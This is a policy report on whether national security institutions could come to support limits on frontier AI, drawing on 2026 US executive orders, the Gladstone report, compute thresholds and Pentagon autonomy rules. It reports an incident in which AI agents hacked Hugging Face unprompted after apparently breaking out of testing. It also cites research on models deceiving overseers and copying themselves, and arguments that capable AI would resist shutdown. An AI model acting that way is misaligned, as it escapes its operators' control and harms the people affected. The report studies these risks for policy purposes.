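# Whether national security institutions could come to favor restraint on frontier AI

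## What is being asked, and of which institutions

National security institutions are the military, the intelligence agencies and the parts of government that handle arms control, export control and homeland defense, along with the councils that coordinate them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems, and some researchers, officials and company employees believe the companies could lose control of them. One proposal is to limit how fast or how far anyone may develop them. The question is whether national security institutions, which are responsible for a state's survival, could come to support such limits for their own reasons.

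National security institutions look like poor candidates for favoring restraint on frontier AI. Armed forces and intelligence services helped drive the nuclear arms race, and a presidential memo of June 2026 pushed American security agencies to move faster on AI (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). But these institutions also have a duty to protect the state from anything that could destroy it, including dangers created at home.

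The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, has sought access to frontier AI while warning of its dangers. A top NSA official said in August 2026 that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported later that year that the agency had described new discoveries by frontier AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to the systems that protect key information. The NSA recommended stronger encryption and isolating systems that cannot be repaired immediately. Restraint would appeal to such an agency only if its officials believed that frontier AI posed a danger that better defenses and a head start would not remove.

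### Who can decide what

In the United States several bodies share the relevant powers, and none below the president holds enough of them to slow AI development alone.

The Defense Department buys, tests and fields AI for the armed forces. As a customer, it can insist on controllability, meaning that operators can predict, direct, interrupt and shut down a system. The administration calls it the Department of War, under an executive order of September 2025. The House passed a bill in July 2026 that would put the name into law (Associated Press, *House votes for Department of War renaming*, 2026), but Congress had still not given final approval in late October (Defence24, *Trouble at the US Department of War. Are Trump’s plans falling apart?*, 2026).

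The intelligence agencies, which the Director of National Intelligence oversees, mostly warn and advise, but in June 2026 Executive Order 14409 gave them something closer to the power to decide. The order created a voluntary scheme in which the government sees new models before the public does. The NSA uses a secret benchmark to determine which models count as frontier models, as Heise explained in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. In October the president chose the director, Jay Clayton, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models, and the possible downsides of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

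Despite its name, the Force deals with AI in general, because an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed the executive branch to write "super intelligence" wherever it would have written "artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the rest of this report does too, except in official names.

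The State Department's nonproliferation bureau works on agreements that keep dangerous weapons from spreading. It has no authority over AI companies. It would matter if the United States wanted a limit on frontier AI that other governments also observed, because the bureau's staff know how to negotiate such agreements and check compliance.

The Commerce Department administers export controls on civilian technology, including advanced chips, and can block sales to foreign buyers. According to the policy writer Leicht in *Locked Down*, the administration's export controls on Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, took it off the market altogether. Commerce also houses the government's civilian AI testing center, which has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at U.S. Center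 for AI Safety* (2026). The article adds that officials recently asked the center to report informally to the White House.

All of these bodies answer to the president. Leicht suggests that a president could quickly turn a private AI company into a "locked-down quasi-governmental body" by using the existing arms export regulations, the commercial export regulations, and the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry toward defense needs. Congress could go further by passing new laws. The agencies themselves can warn, license, test and decline to buy. If they came to favor restraint, they would probably contribute most by recommending it and vouching for it to politicians who trust them on matters of survival.

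The comparable British institutions are the Ministry of Defence, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a National Security Council under the prime minister, and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government. In China, the People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, the Ministry of State Security runs civilian intelligence, and the Ministry of Commerce handles export controls. The Communist Party's Central National Security Commission coordinates security policy above the ministries.

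### A scale of restraint

People use "restraint" for measures that have little in common. Access restrictions limit who may obtain or use an existing system, while development restraint limits the building of more capable ones. The scale below runs from the mildest measure to the most severe.

1. **Restricting access.** Parts of the NSA lost the use of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the White House imposed limits, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).
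2. **Delaying a release.** OpenAI tried to release its 5.6 series of models and held off for a while because the administration told it to, according to Leicht.
3. **Requiring tests before training goes on.** A government could make a developer stop a training run at a set point, hand the unfinished model to examiners, and resume only if the model passed.
4. **Capping or slowing development.** Governments could agree on a ceiling for the computing power that goes into any one training run.
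5. **Halting it.** In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

Steps one and two do not restrict work on the next model. Under Executive Order 14409, the government may examine a new model for up to 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier draft, as GigaLaw noted in *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. The developer's researchers do not have to stop work on the successor during that period.

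Support for an early step, such as tighter access, is not evidence of support for a later one that would slow development. An official whose only aim is to beat China has good reasons to want the first two steps. Keeping a model from foreign buyers protects the American lead, and a preview gives the government a month with a system that its rivals do not have, but a cap threatens that lead. The June memo shows how easily support for tighter access fits with a wish to stay ahead. It told agencies to guard frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries and also to deepen their partnerships with AI companies.

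The steps have one practical connection. Leicht expects that once the NSA sees models first, officials will realize they could intervene and will begin to drag out evaluations when something worries them. An agency that tests finished models also acquires some of the staff and equipment it would need to test unfinished ones. This makes the third step easier to take, but doesn't show whether anyone wants to take it.

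### Loss of control, and how it differs from misuse

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, in which systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes this definition.

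In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a small-scale example, which Mint recounts in *AI national security threat*. AI agents had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a technology startup, though nobody had instructed them to. According to Leicht, the model had broken out of testing to carry out the attack.

Suppose instead that a foreign intelligence service had stolen the same model and ordered it to break into the same company. The damage might be identical, but this would be misuse, because the system would be obeying an enemy's orders. Against misuse, a state can secure the model, hunt for the thief and threaten retaliation. These measures help little if the dangerous copy is the one in the owner's data center, working for the owner. Fear of misuse therefore leads naturally to the first step on the scale, while fear of losing control gives a reason to consider the last three.

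A loss of control also has to be large enough to concern a defense ministry. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts such events into three bands. A "deviation" does some harm but stays below the economic threshold that the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies use to define national-level events. A "bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and a "strict" loss of control is permanent. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a deviation on that scale. The argument for restraint rests on the two higher bands, and nobody has yet seen a strict loss of control.

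Loss of control also partly overlaps with misuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on advanced AI as a security problem, separates loss of control from threats from rival states and terrorists. But one of the three routes to loss of control it describes is an individual deliberately unleashing a powerful system. The other two are growing dependence on automation, and automated AI research that outpaces its safeguards.

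Officials who warn about AI often mean misuse. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that misuse came first when 111 national security practitioners ranked threats. A general's warning about AI is evidence in the argument over restraint only if it is at least partly about the other danger.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

A real danger does not automatically become a security priority. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks, but governments treat traffic safety as ordinary policy and terrorism as grounds for surveillance and war. In *Security* (1998), the political scientists Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde offered a theory of what they called securitization, the process by which an issue comes to be treated as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures.

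Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) uses quotations from the book to lay out the four elements of the process. First, a speaker, usually someone in authority, declares that a threat is urgent and existential. Second, the speaker names what the threat endangers, something with a legitimate claim to survive. The theorists call this the referent object, and it is most often the state, though in macrosecuritization, a later extension of the theory, it is humanity as a whole. Third, an audience, which may be the public or other members of the elite, has to accept the claim. The fourth element is an exceptional measure that ordinary rules and procedures would not have allowed.

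Until the audience agrees, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". In the case of AI, the speaker might be an intelligence director who tells the president and Congress that an uncontrollable system could end the American state. If they are not persuaded, AI remains a matter of ordinary policy.

By this standard, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mild. Its opening section credits American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also refers to "new national security considerations", which is much weaker than declaring that the state's existence is at stake.

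Scholars disagree about when securitization has succeeded. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, drops the requirement that an audience approve. She requires three things: someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, the speaker or someone acting on the speaker's instructions changes behavior, and the speaker justifies the change by that same threat. Her test is more useful for judging governments because it depends on both their conduct and the reason for it. If officials adopted a rule to keep a model out of Chinese hands and defended it by pointing to China, that would not show that they had securitized loss of control.

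The theory leaves open whether the exceptional measures officials request will restrain AI or accelerate it. Two officials can agree that AI threatens the nation's existence, yet one may ask for a halt and the other for a crash program to build it first. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, argues that the theory explains well why AI reached the security agenda but offers little on how governments then act, which depends on the habits of local institutions.

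States also face constant pressure to race. When one state acts to make itself safer, others cannot tell whether its purpose is defensive, and they take precautions that leave everyone less safe. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. Anyone who hopes security institutions will support limits on AI must therefore persuade them both that AI could destroy the state and that a limit protects the state better than a lead does.

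There are three arguments that national security institutions could be persuaded to favor restraint on frontier AI: loss of control is itself a threat to the state, armed forces need systems they can control, and rivals could deter one another. One proposal for such deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The two opposing arguments are that being first will always look safer, and that security control brings secrecy and state possession instead of limits. This report tests the five arguments by asking what officials believe, what the US government did in 2026, how the American security establishment came to accept some limits on nuclear weapons, and whether rival states would accept limits that each could verify the other was keeping.

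## The case that losing control of AI threatens the state

The most direct argument that security institutions could favor restraint is that an AI system nobody controls would be the kind of enemy they already plan for. The argument has three steps.

1. A sufficiently capable AI system outside human control could attack computer networks, infrastructure or people on a scale that only states have managed so far.
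2. Armed forces and intelligence agencies already have the job of defending the country against anyone with that much power.
3. Nobody may be able to deter or contain such a system once it is loose, so the surest defense is to stop anyone from building it, domestic companies included, until the builders can show that they can control it.

The argument depends most on the claim about scale. If that claim is false, a runaway system is a problem for the developer's engineers and perhaps for the police. Hardly anyone disputes the claim about the agencies' duties. The step from defense to prevention is the weakest, because an agency can agree that the danger is real and still respond with better monitoring, emergency teams or more powerful AI of its own.

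*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) offers some support for the claim about scale and for the move to prevention. Generous, Cook and Pruet write from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They cite research in which large models deceived their human overseers, changed people's opinions more effectively than human persuaders did, and showed some potential to copy themselves onto other machines. They argue that a system combining stronger versions of these abilities would think at least as well as a person and act with the speed and reach of software.

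They also doubt that anyone could deter an AI system that had escaped human control. Deterrence works on an adversary that perceives a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behavior to avoid punishment. A system that had secured its own computing power and energy might do none of this, and sanctions, lawsuits or even bombing might have little effect. If a state can't protect itself by threatening retaliation, preventing the system from being built looks much more attractive.

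There is still little evidence that an uncontrolled AI could threaten a state. Researchers have mostly observed these abilities separately and in experiments, and nobody has seen one system combine them against a country. The Hugging Face break-in did far less damage than a hostile state could. Generous and colleagues acknowledge that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term.

### A plan for the State Department

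*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) is the most detailed version of the argument to come out of a US government contract. The government seems to have been poorly organized to hear it. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris had been briefing American officials on AI since 2021. Officials at many of the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant, but said that another team or department was responsible for dealing with them.

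Late that year the brothers found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams work with other agencies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone AI, the brothers' four-person company, won the $250,000 contract. Their co-author, Mark Beall, had worked at the Defense Department.

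The three spent thirteen months on the plan and spoke with more than 200 people, including officials in the American, British and Canadian governments, staff of large cloud companies, security experts, and employees of the frontier AI companies, some of whom spoke informally. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO Media's interview *Avoiding extinction* that the authors had sought out skeptics as well as worried researchers. They also ran workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction looked for flaws in the analysis and recommendations.

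Harris and colleagues sort the dangers into two categories. Weaponization means someone uses an AI system to design or carry out a catastrophic attack, perhaps after stealing the system from its American developer. Loss of control means a future system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". This is much the same as the permanent, "strict" loss of control in the classification described earlier.

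In an explanation of how control might fail, which VentureBeat quoted in 2024, they argue that a highly capable system with a goal its makers did not intend would look for effective ways to achieve it, even if it hated no one. For most goals, those ways include gaining power by preventing a shutdown, taking control of its surroundings and deceiving people who might interfere. They add that competition makes both dangers worse, since a company that expects the first developer of human-level AI to collect most of the profits has little reason to slow down for safety.

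The plan's best-known phrase is "WMD-like", wording that suited a nonproliferation bureau. The plan says that AI is creating new categories of risk that resemble weapons of mass destruction or help people make them. A model that taught a terrorist to make a nerve agent would be "WMD-enabling", while a system that caused comparable damage by its own actions would be "WMD-like". A footnote extends "catastrophic" as far as human extinction.

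They propose five "lines of effort":

1. Within one to three years, the executive branch would set up an observatory to follow advanced AI, impose interim safety rules on developers, create a task force to oversee the rules, and place controls, including export controls, on the AI supply chain.
2. Agencies would train their staff, agree on the warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans.
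3. The government would pay for research on AI safety and alignment, which is the work of making systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and would develop standards.
4. Congress would create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with the power to write rules and to license the development and deployment of AI. It would also make developers liable for harm and define emergency powers.
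5. Governments would write the safeguards into international law, with a new agency to monitor compliance and an agreement among allies to control the supply chain.

The Gladstone report recommended that Congress outlaw training models above a certain amount of computing power and require companies to get permission to train and deploy models above a lower amount, TIME reported. The regulator could raise the limit as evidence of safety grew, or lower it if existing models proved dangerous. The report also said authorities should "urgently" consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, possibly with jail time for violations. The proposed emergency powers extended to a general moratorium, according to *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), a long review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

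These proposals would substantially restrain AI development through conditions on training, a cap and, in an emergency, a halt. Jeremie Harris nevertheless told GZERO Media that the question was not how to stop AI development but how to add "common-sense safeguards", and he told VentureBeat that a full stop was unrealistic. The proposals are consistent with these statements only if the cap rises over time. How severe the cap would be in the meantime depends on where it starts.

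### Where the compute limits would fall

Harris and colleagues give example limits on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They base these limits on "breakout" time, which in arms control is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. For AI, it is how long someone would need to train from scratch a system that equals the best existing one. A regulator would decide how much warning the country needed and work backward to a compute limit. The example regime aims to keep anyone at least 18 months away from an equivalent of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, under worst-case assumptions.

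In the example tiers Mowshowitz set out, Tier 2 starts at 10²³ operations. Tier 3 starts at 10²⁴, or with a score of 70 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A leak of a Tier 3 model's weights was considered a possible national security risk. Tier 4 starts at 10²⁵ and covers models too dangerous to develop for now. The table lists these figures with other thresholds from the period.

| Training compute (operations) | What starts or falls there |
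|---|---|
| 10²³ | Tier 2 in Gladstone's example |
| 10²⁴ | Tier 3 |
| 10²⁵ | Tier 4, where training would be illegal; also the EU's threshold for extra safety duties |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, by an outside estimate |
| 10²⁶ | Threshold in the US executive order of 2023 |
| 10²⁷ | Lowest outright ban that Mowshowitz thought realistic |

GPT-4 had therefore used about twice the compute that the example ban would have allowed. TIME described the ban's threshold as just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, but by Mowshowitz's figures both already exceeded it. He objected that such a regime would mean going backward from models the public already used.

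Edouard Harris replied that the figures were illustrations, meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway, so the plan should have used numbers its authors would defend. He has a point, because readers need to look at a plan's numbers to know what it would do to the industry.

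The frontier has since moved further from that line. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) placed frontier models at between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. A short-lived American export rule of January 2025 defined the frontier as 10²⁶, which Harithas (2025) noted was ten times the level of GPT-4's generation. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than that generation and almost certainly took more compute than GPT-4, so the example cap would forbid training any of them. Exact comparisons are difficult because outsiders depend on estimates or the companies' word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to verify the compute developers report.

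Gladstone's example looks less unusual beside later proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would cap training compute for everyone, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Two of those caps are at or below Gladstone's example, even though frontier training runs had grown by the time they were proposed.

### What became of it, and how good its evidence was

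The plan shows that one State Department bureau thought it was worth spending $250,000 to investigate whether AI might escape control. It isn't evidence that the department believed this might happen, because the first page carries a disclaimer that the contents don't reflect the views of the department or the US government.

The bureau's conclusion is unknown. The department did not respond when TIME asked about the outcome, and there is no public sign that it added AI to the risks it monitors.

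Congress did not create the regulator or outlaw large training runs. Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had told TIME that a ban was "extremely unlikely" without some outside shock. He pointed out that American policy at the time used compute thresholds to trigger reporting and extra requirements, never to make training illegal. Gladstone AI (2024) followed up that June with a shorter guide urging Congress to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protection. By then, Beall had left to start a political action committee for AI safety legislation.

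Even the reporting requirement did not last. *Keep the Future Human* (2023, later revised) describes the 2023 executive order behind it as "now-rescinded". It also proposes that the executive branch ask companies to halt training runs above 10²⁷ operations "for reasons of national security", so the argument lasted longer than Gladstone's plan. The voluntary scheme of June 2026 gives the government an early look at finished models, whereas Gladstone's regulator would have licensed their training. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions the closest parallel to the emergency powers, a bipartisan bill that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems.

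A small contractor's report can be ignored because nobody is responsible for the issue, and officials had told the Harrises from the start that nobody was. This record therefore doesn't settle whether the argument is sound. But it is evidence against the idea that the security establishment only needed someone to explain the danger to it.

The evidence also had weaknesses. Mowshowitz already shared most of the authors' worries but thought the document would not convince an informed skeptic. The alarming accounts from inside AI companies came from about three of the roughly 200 people interviewed. A skeptic could assume that these were the three most worried, and Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of interviewees thought their company was unprepared. Jeremie Harris said that he had consulted skeptics and weapons experts, which answers the charge that he spoke only to people who agreed with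 him, but his account doesn't include the share Mowshowitz wanted.

Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with "global and irreversible" effects during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. No such catastrophe happened. This doesn't prove the estimates wrong, since an event with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen, but it gives no reason to trust them either.

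On loss of control, the authors conceded that they lacked direct evidence either way and had to rely on theory. The experiments that the Los Alamos authors cite and the Hugging Face break-in now provide some direct evidence on whether systems can act against their operators' intentions. How much damage they could do if nobody stopped them remains a matter of theory.

### From misuse to rogue AI

Gladstone's report was unusual in giving loss of control equal weight. In October 2022, the month the nonproliferation bureau asked for bids, the State Department also asked its International Security Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, to study what AI meant for arms control. According to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster*, the board's November 2023 report warned mainly that AI would make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop. It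 also recommended using AI to spot early signs of foreign nuclear weapons programs.

The Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction took a similar view in a report released in June 2024. The office had concentrated on people who might use AI to make chemical and biological weapons. Its head, Mary Ellen Callahan, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that she had become "more sanguine" after studying the subject, partly because physically making such weapons remains hard. The office was not asking for new regulations at first, and its position did not require a limit on building more capable models.

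In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) tried to bring loss of control into the government's ordinary emergency planning. They imagined a company whose new model makes its AI research ten times faster. Tests suggest that the model may soon be able to deceive its overseers and break out of the company's systems, but the company keeps using the model because it fears a less careful competitor. Some officials in the scenario know that AI progress could run away this way, but they rank that risk below China and AI-enabled weapons.

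The paper suggests stationing government auditors inside AI companies, opening a hotline for employees, running emergency drills and agreeing in advance on the signs that would trigger a response. With these measures, the government would at least know that it had an emergency. In the scenario, however, the dangerous model already exists by the time the warning comes.

By the end of 2024, better-established figures had taken up the issue. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), including the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, argued that the US government should be formally responsible for evaluating both hostile use of the most advanced models by people or governments and the loss of control of a "misaligned, highly capable model". They took no position on how close or how dangerous human-level AI was.

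Most of the essay concerns hostile users, and its remedies would make governments more involved with frontier AI. Evaluators would have to build or adapt models specifically to test how much harm the models could do, since an agency can't design defenses against something it has never examined. The authors come closest to restraint with a "playbook" for when AI begins to improve itself substantially. Governments would need enough access to the leading models to decide whether to take extraordinary measures to secure them. The authors leave open whether governments should push toward human-level AI themselves.

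In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organization with close ties to the Pentagon, included loss of control as one of the five, under the heading "artificial entities with agency." The other four were sudden new weapons, shifts in the balance of power, amateurs able to build weapons of mass destruction, and instability between states.

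The Los Alamos paper of November 2025 went further and described a rogue AI as a possible "state-level" threat that existing defense doctrine overlooks. In response, Generous and colleagues ask for closer monitoring, including the study of rogue AI on a computer cut off from all networks; better secrecy, because today's models learn from public discussions of how to catch them; and trained teams with equipment already in place. They do not ask for limits on building such systems. Elsewhere, they call for closer partnerships with AI companies and a large computing facility where AI agents would do defense research.

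Between 2023 and 2025, loss of control went from a marginal topic in this literature to one with its own heading, while the proposed remedies became milder. Different people wrote these documents, so the change does not show that any one institution revised its view. But it suggests that the step from defense to prevention is a real gap in the argument, since experts close to the security establishment have accepted that a rogue AI could threaten the state and then recommended preparing for one.

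A defender of restraint can answer that it makes little sense to prepare for an adversary that nobody can deter and that may have read the plans. By the Los Alamos paper's own reasoning, a response team might arrive too late to matter. The paper doesn't address this objection.

### How far the weapons comparison holds

Gladstone's phrase encourages officials to treat AI like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments limit by treaty and export control. The comparison holds well in two respects.

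One reason to treat losing control of AI as a threat to the state is that it could kill very large numbers of people, if the forecasts are right. A danger of that scale belongs with national security whatever its technical cause. However, the damage from an uncontrolled AI is an extrapolation, while the effect of a nuclear weapon on a city is well known.

Proliferation is another concern. Once someone publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that if someone later turns such a model into a weapon, "you just take the damage". A model is a file, so it spreads more easily than a bomb, but the chips that train it are harder to copy. According to Zelikow and colleagues, the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the hardware supply chains outside China, so a group of supplier countries might control chips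 somewhat as the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls nuclear exports.

The comparison with nuclear and chemical weapons fails badly on commercial value. Hardly anyone outside a government wants a nuclear warhead, and a country that gives up nerve gas loses no useful product. Wasil and colleagues observe that many of the capabilities that make AI models valuable, such as planning and software engineering, would also make them dangerous if someone misused them or lost control of them. Limiting those capabilities would therefore make the models less valuable. Private companies own the technology and expect to earn enormous sums from it. Zelikow and colleagues list this private control first among their reasons for doubting that past arms control is a good template.

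There is also no clear line between an AI weapon and an AI tool. An inspector can recognize a warhead, but a model that writes software for a bank may also be able to attack the bank's network. Compute limits are meant to avoid this problem by regulating something measurable. But compute is an indirect measure of what a model can do, as the Harvard JOLT Digest points out, because better data and training methods produce a capable model with fewer operations. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Harris and colleagues admitted that such progress could eventually make compute controls impractical. They suggested that a regulator might block the publication of research on efficiency, but conceded that this might hurt the American industry and prove unworkable.

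Responding to doubts about whether controls can work, Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that AI offers technical advantages of its own, such as chips with features that could help governments verify that others are complying with a treaty. Governments would still have to decide which models were too dangerous to build.

An AI system that its operators could not control would threaten the country that built it, possibly before it threatened anyone else. This is the difference from nuclear weapons that matters most for restraint. People fear nuclear weapons mainly in an enemy's hands. A country's own arsenal can cause accidents, but a warhead doesn't develop plans or resist being dismantled. Biological weapons are a closer parallel, since a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory infects people nearby regardless of who owns it.

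Calling AI a "weapon of mass destruction" tends to hide the risk of losing control of it. Mowshowitz claims that most people in national security respond only to specific, concrete scenarios, and that many can imagine only a foreign human enemy. He concludes that advocates have to emphasize such threats when talking to them, even though he thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere. That approach gives officials little reason to ask whether American companies should build the next model.

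## The case from the military's need for controllable systems

Even an officer who doubts that AI will ever threaten the country can have a professional reason to fear AI that nobody can control. Commanders plan assuming that their units will move, hold fire and stop when ordered. A force that doesn't reliably obey can hit the wrong target, start a fight its own side didn't want, or keep shooting after a ceasefire.

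If armed forces need systems they can control, they should be among the first to oppose uncontrollable ones. Politicians should find them believable, because generals are not known for disliking powerful weapons. If generals told a president that a new kind of AI was too unpredictable to use, their warning would be harder to dismiss than the same warning from a campaigner.

Biological weapons offer a precedent. When President Nixon renounced them in 1969, he cited their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and many officials doubted the weapons had much military use. An international ban followed in 1972. But the United States still had nuclear weapons, so it gave up little. Armed forces have no obvious substitute for AI, which could give them faster intelligence, cheaper drones and better logistics.

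Paul Scharre, a former soldier who worked on the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applies the worry to whole wars. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he asked how anyone would control escalation or end a war fought at superhuman speed, and said there were no good answers yet.

A more famous version of the worry was fictional. In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, an Air Force colonel, described a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from attacking. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023). The story illustrates what officers might fear, but it is not evidence of how any weapon behaves.

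The hard step in the argument is getting from "we won't use it" to "nobody should build it". A military analyst can easily accept the first without the second, as an essay in The Republic of Agora (2025) shows. The essay holds that the United States can't responsibly rely on military AI unless it can predict the effects, but also that the country urgently needs the benefits because China has grown stronger and American power to deter a war is fading. Someone who accepts both claims will want reliable AI soon.

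### What the Pentagon's rules require

In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five principles for its own use of AI. Systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The first four cover human accountability, unintended bias, methods that staff can understand and audit, and testing for a defined use.

Of the Defense Department's 2020 AI principles, "governable" comes closest to controllability. It requires engineers to design systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate if they start behaving in unintended ways. An AI that could hide its behavior from operators or resist a shutdown would not meet this requirement. The principle doesn't cover what should happen if no available system meets it, because few people in the department at the time expected shutting a system down to be the difficult part.

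Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, turns similar ideas into procedure. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It applies mainly to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its requirements fall under three headings.

- **Human judgment.** Designers must make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quoted from the 2023 text. This does not mean that a person approves every shot. "Appropriate" leaves room for a commander to choose an area, a time and a type of target and then let the weapon work.
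- **Testing.** The weapon has to perform as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for instructions. Later changes to the system mean more testing.
- **Senior review.** Most such weapons need approval before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The under secretary for research joins them at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

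Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive doesn't prohibit any category of weapon, although reviewers can reject a weapon.

These rules suit a missile better than they suit a frontier model. A missile is built for one task, and testers can list the conditions in which it will perform it. A general-purpose model can write software, summarize intercepted messages and suggest targets, and a small change in its instructions can change the result. Much of its military use also falls outside the directive, since a chatbot that helps an analyst choose a target does not itself attack anything. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, raises the more basic problem that "autonomous weapons"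 has no agreed definition.

### The rewriting of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gives the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires officials to review it every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command".

The same document requires agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to prioritize research on those properties. On paper, then, presidential policy requires controllability across the whole security establishment, not only in weapons.

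The White House's definition of controllability is looser than the 2020 principle, however. It is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results "and take corrective action as needed". Switching a system off would count as corrective action, but so might correcting its output or restarting it. The definition doesn't require that operators be able to predict what the system will do, or that a shutdown work on a system that resists it.

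The orders about speed are more specific. Agencies must make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to security staff "without delay". They had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that new models from several companies arrive quickly. The aim is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to government employees. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), refers to "surging demand" for AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

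Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, sounded less eager. At a special forces conference in Florida, he spoke of the need to be "very careful" about how troops bring AI into the use of lethal force, AP reported. His concern was how the military uses AI, and he was speaking to people who will use it.

The 90 days ran out on September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the new directive. News coverage since then does not appear to mention one. *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, says the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. Until the Pentagon publishes a text, the 2023 requirements on testing and senior review are the best guide to what it demands, though outsiders cannot tell which of them will remain.

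### The nuclear exception

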